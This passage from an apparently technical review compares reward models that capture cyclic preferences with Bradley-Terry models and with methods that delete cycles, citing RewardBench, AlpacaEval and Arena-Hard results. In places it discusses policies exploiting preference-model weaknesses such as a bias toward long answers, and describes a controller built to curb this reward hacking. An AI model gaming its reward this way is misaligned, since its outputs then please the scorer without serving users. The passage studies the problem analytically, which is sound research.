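The trained model does not separate the two parts this cleanly. Its cyclic score would be purely cyclic if the response vectors averaged to zero. In one model, where each vector has length 1, Huang and colleagues measured an average of (0.13, −0.51), which has length 0.53. They acknowledge that the cyclic part may also capture some of the ranking.

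### Do the gains come from cycles?

Experiments on artificial cycles confirm that these models can represent them. Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, by switching the criterion from one pair to the next. Their model predicted 100% of comparisons correctly on four sets of 216 to 363 examples, while the Bradley-Terry model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. Any ranking gets at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so 62.9% is near the Bradley-Terry model's ceiling of 66.7%, although Zhang and colleagues describe its scores as close to random guessing. The results do not show that people hold such cycles, since the experiment created them by switching the criterion.

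Huang and colleagues added a response that beat every response in the cycle. The hybrid model and a two-block General Preference Model both learned this dominant response first and the cycle afterwards, but the hybrid model learned the dominant response faster and ended with higher accuracy. A one-block General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle.

The gains are smaller and harder to explain on real preference data. RewardBench tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses. Both groups started from Gemma-2B and trained on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection.

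| Model | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 74.85% | 79.76% |
| General Preference Model, one block | 80.33% | 80.99% |
| General Preference Model, two blocks | 80.43% | 80.79% |
| Hybrid, one block plus a reward | Not run | 82.20% |

The gain from one block fell from 5.5 points to 1.2, almost entirely because the Bradley-Terry baseline did better in the second study. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the one-block gain was below one point in both studies. Details unrelated to cycles matter about as much. In the ablations by Zhang and colleagues, removing the limit on vector length raised the one-block Gemma score from 80.33% to 81.80%. Accuracy on separate pairs also cannot directly measure whether a model represents cycles, because a model that gives each response a single score could get every pair right.

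The hybrid model's results on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses, have the same limitation. It averaged 57.63% with Gemma-2B, against 56.40% for the best General Preference Model and 55.93% for Bradley-Terry. Huang and colleagues emphasise its lead on questions with several equally good answers. With Llama, that lead was 74.51% to 73.53%, which corresponds to 76 correct answers against 75 out of 102.

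Training a policy is a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with SPPO and with a variant, General Preference Optimization (GPO), that uses log-odds instead of win rates. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds, starting from a version of Llama-3-8B that scored about 23% on both measures.

| Preference model size and method | Bradley-Terry, raw | General, raw | Bradley-Terry, length-adjusted | General, length-adjusted |
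|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, SPPO | 42.12% | 45.61% | 40.01% | 36.06% |
| 2 billion, GPO | 44.20% | 48.25% | 42.21% | 37.74% |
| 8 billion, SPPO | 40.92% | 41.64% | 42.55% | 39.45% |
| 8 billion, GPO | 38.56% | 41.54% | 40.37% | 38.98% |

Policies trained with the General Preference Model have higher raw win rates than those trained with Bradley-Terry in every comparison, but lower length-adjusted ones, because they write longer answers. In the last row, their answers had an average length of 3,249, compared with 1,969 for Bradley-Terry. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may better capture the value of comprehensive answers. It may equally have learned a stronger bias towards length, which is unrelated to cycles.

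Huang and colleagues also varied the weight of the cyclic part during training. In round t, their method multiplies the ranking part by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − λ/√t. With λ = 1, the cyclic part has no weight in the first round, 29% of its normal weight in the second and 42% in the third, while the ranking part has between 1.6 and 2 times its normal weight. Of the values of λ they compared, this one gave the best length-adjusted win rate, 41.90%. Normal weight for both parts throughout gave 40.62%, and the reverse schedule, which began with cycles alone, gave 38.66%. They interpret this as a benefit of learning general quality before finer distinctions. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the policy did better when cycles counted for less. A Bradley-Terry model with equally amplified rewards would help separate the two explanations, but they did not train a policy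 with one.

### Several scores in reinforcement learning

The largest gains come from Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. They start from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to a prompt and rewards each one according to how far its score lies above or below the group average. Their version uses a General Preference Model with three blocks and groups of eight responses:

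1. In each block, compute each response's average score against the other seven.
2. Rescale these averages so that every block has the same spread within the group.
3. Add up the blocks, using the weights that the preference model assigns for the prompt.

A controller also tracks how much of the variation between responses comes from each block. If the variation becomes concentrated in one block, the controller reduces that block's weight and strengthens the drift penalty. This is meant to stop the policy from exploiting a single weakness in the preference model, such as a bias toward long answers.

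Starting from Llama-3-8B, the method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.92% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward of the same size. Its answers were also shorter, with an average length of 1,600 against 1,893. The ablations attribute the gain to several parts of the design:

- With one block, the win rate was 44.21%. With two it was 51.86%, and with six it was 55.74%.
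- Rescaling all blocks together instead of separately gave 52.34% and raised the average length to 2,104.
- Switching off the controller cost 3.67 points after three passes over the data.

Every model in these ablations can represent cycles, since even a single block can represent rock-paper-scissors. The 12 points gained between one block and three therefore cannot come simply from being able to represent cycles. Extra capacity, separate rescaling and better control of reward hacking are more likely causes. A control model with three ordinary reward scores, rescaled in the same way, would test this directly because it has the same number of blocks but no cycles within any of them.

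The rescaling also changes the game's payoffs. Suppose a group has two responses, and A beats B by 0.9 in a block with weight 1, while B beats A by 0.1 in a block with weight 1.2. The preference model favours A, because 0.9 − 0.12 = 0.78. After rescaling, both blocks have the same spread, so B wins because its block has the larger weight. With fixed weights the payoffs remain complementary, but the majorities can differ from those of the preference model. The method's success on benchmarks is therefore not evidence that its policy approaches that model's equilibrium.

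### Deleting cycles as noise

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, take the opposite view, that cycles in a language model's verdicts are mostly random errors. They measure the cycle incidence rate, the share of prompts on which a judge's verdicts about a group of responses contain at least one cycle. With four responses per prompt, the rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A low rate does not make a judge accurate. Qwen3-32B had a rate of 2.3% and an accuracy of 76.8% with a cautious prompt that produced many ties, compared with 6.7% and 85.7% with a more decisive prompt.

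Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards, turns the verdicts into a ranking before training:

1. Draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair, and no arrow for a tie.
2. Order the responses by repeatedly moving any that lose to nobody to the front and any that beat nobody to the back. If neither kind exists, move the response with the most wins minus losses to the front.
3. Delete every arrow that points against this order.
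4. Reward each response with its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

One arrow per pair makes the verdicts complementary by definition, although an order effect can still point an arrow the wrong way. The argument for deleting arrows assumes that a true ranking exists and that each verdict is independently correct with probability p > 1/2. Under these assumptions, an arrow that badly contradicts the ranking belongs to roughly p / (1 − p) times as many cycles as a correct one. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses, 85.2% of the deleted arrows were errors, compared with 20.1% of all arrows. The simulations contained no genuine cycles, so they show that the method finds errors when errors cause all the cycles.

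Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B five times with each reward and measured its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. Before this training, the model scored 49.1%.

| Reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Win rate, cycles kept | 51.6 ± 1.0% |
| Random deletion in cycles | 51.6 ± 0.9% |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0% |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 ± 1.1% |

The gain over win rates is 1.3 points, about twice its standard error. A comparison with HodgeRank, which fits one score to each response by least squares and ignores the residuals, helps in judging the size of this gain. If the judge compares every pair and declares no ties, HodgeRank's scores are proportional to wins minus losses, so after rescaling within the group they give the same rewards as win rates. HodgeRank and win rates nevertheless differ by 0.9 points, which must come from ties or chance.

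*ELSPR* (2025) applies the same idea to judges' training data. It removes comparisons that create cycles and fine-tunes the judge on the rest. This goes further than changing a reward, because the judge may never learn cycles that reflect real preferences.

### What deletion loses

If no pair ties, the response with the most wins minus losses belongs to the group's Smith set. Topological Consensus Rewards so places the Smith set first in its order, and it never deletes an arrow between a member of the set and a response outside it. A Condorcet winner therefore keeps the top reward, and the deletions affect only the order of responses within a cycle.

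In the earlier example, y1 beats y2 by 55 to 45, y2 beats y3 by 60 to 40, and y3 beats y1 by 70 to 30. The equilibrium policy mixes all three and wins at least half the time against any opponent. Deleting one majority leaves a ranking, and a policy trained on that ranking gives only the top response, so the choice of which majority to delete determines what the policy gives.

| Majority deleted | Policy | Worst-case win rate |
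|---|---|---|
| y1 over y2, 55% | Always y2 | 45% |
| y2 over y3, 60% | Always y3 | 40% |
| y3 over y1, 70% | Always y1 | 30% |

If a cycle reflects real disagreement, deleting the narrowest majority lowers the win rate only slightly, but the policy stops giving two answers that many people prefer. Deleting the widest majority leaves a policy that 70% of people would reject in favour of y3. The arrows record only which response won, not by how much, so the method treats both cases the same way. In a cycle of three responses, each has one win and one loss, so the tie-breaking rule decides which arrow is deleted.

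In practice, deletion may suppress real cycles less than this suggests, because it works on one group at a time. Suppose a policy favours A, and a group contains two copies of A, one B and one C. Without deletion, the scores (wins minus losses) are +1 for C, −1 for B and 0 for each copy of A. Deletion removes the arrow from B to C, which changes C's score to +2 and B's to −2. Rescaling within the group then gives the same rewards as before, so training still pushes the policy from A towards C, as self-play on the full cycle would.

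Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove valid preferences when genuine cycles dominate. They suggest weighting arrows by the judge's confidence, comparing several judges, and checking whether the same cycle recurs across samples, but leave all three to future work. Confidence weights would help protect the wide majorities in the table. A recurring cycle would not be enough to identify real disagreement, since a single judge can make the same mistake every time.
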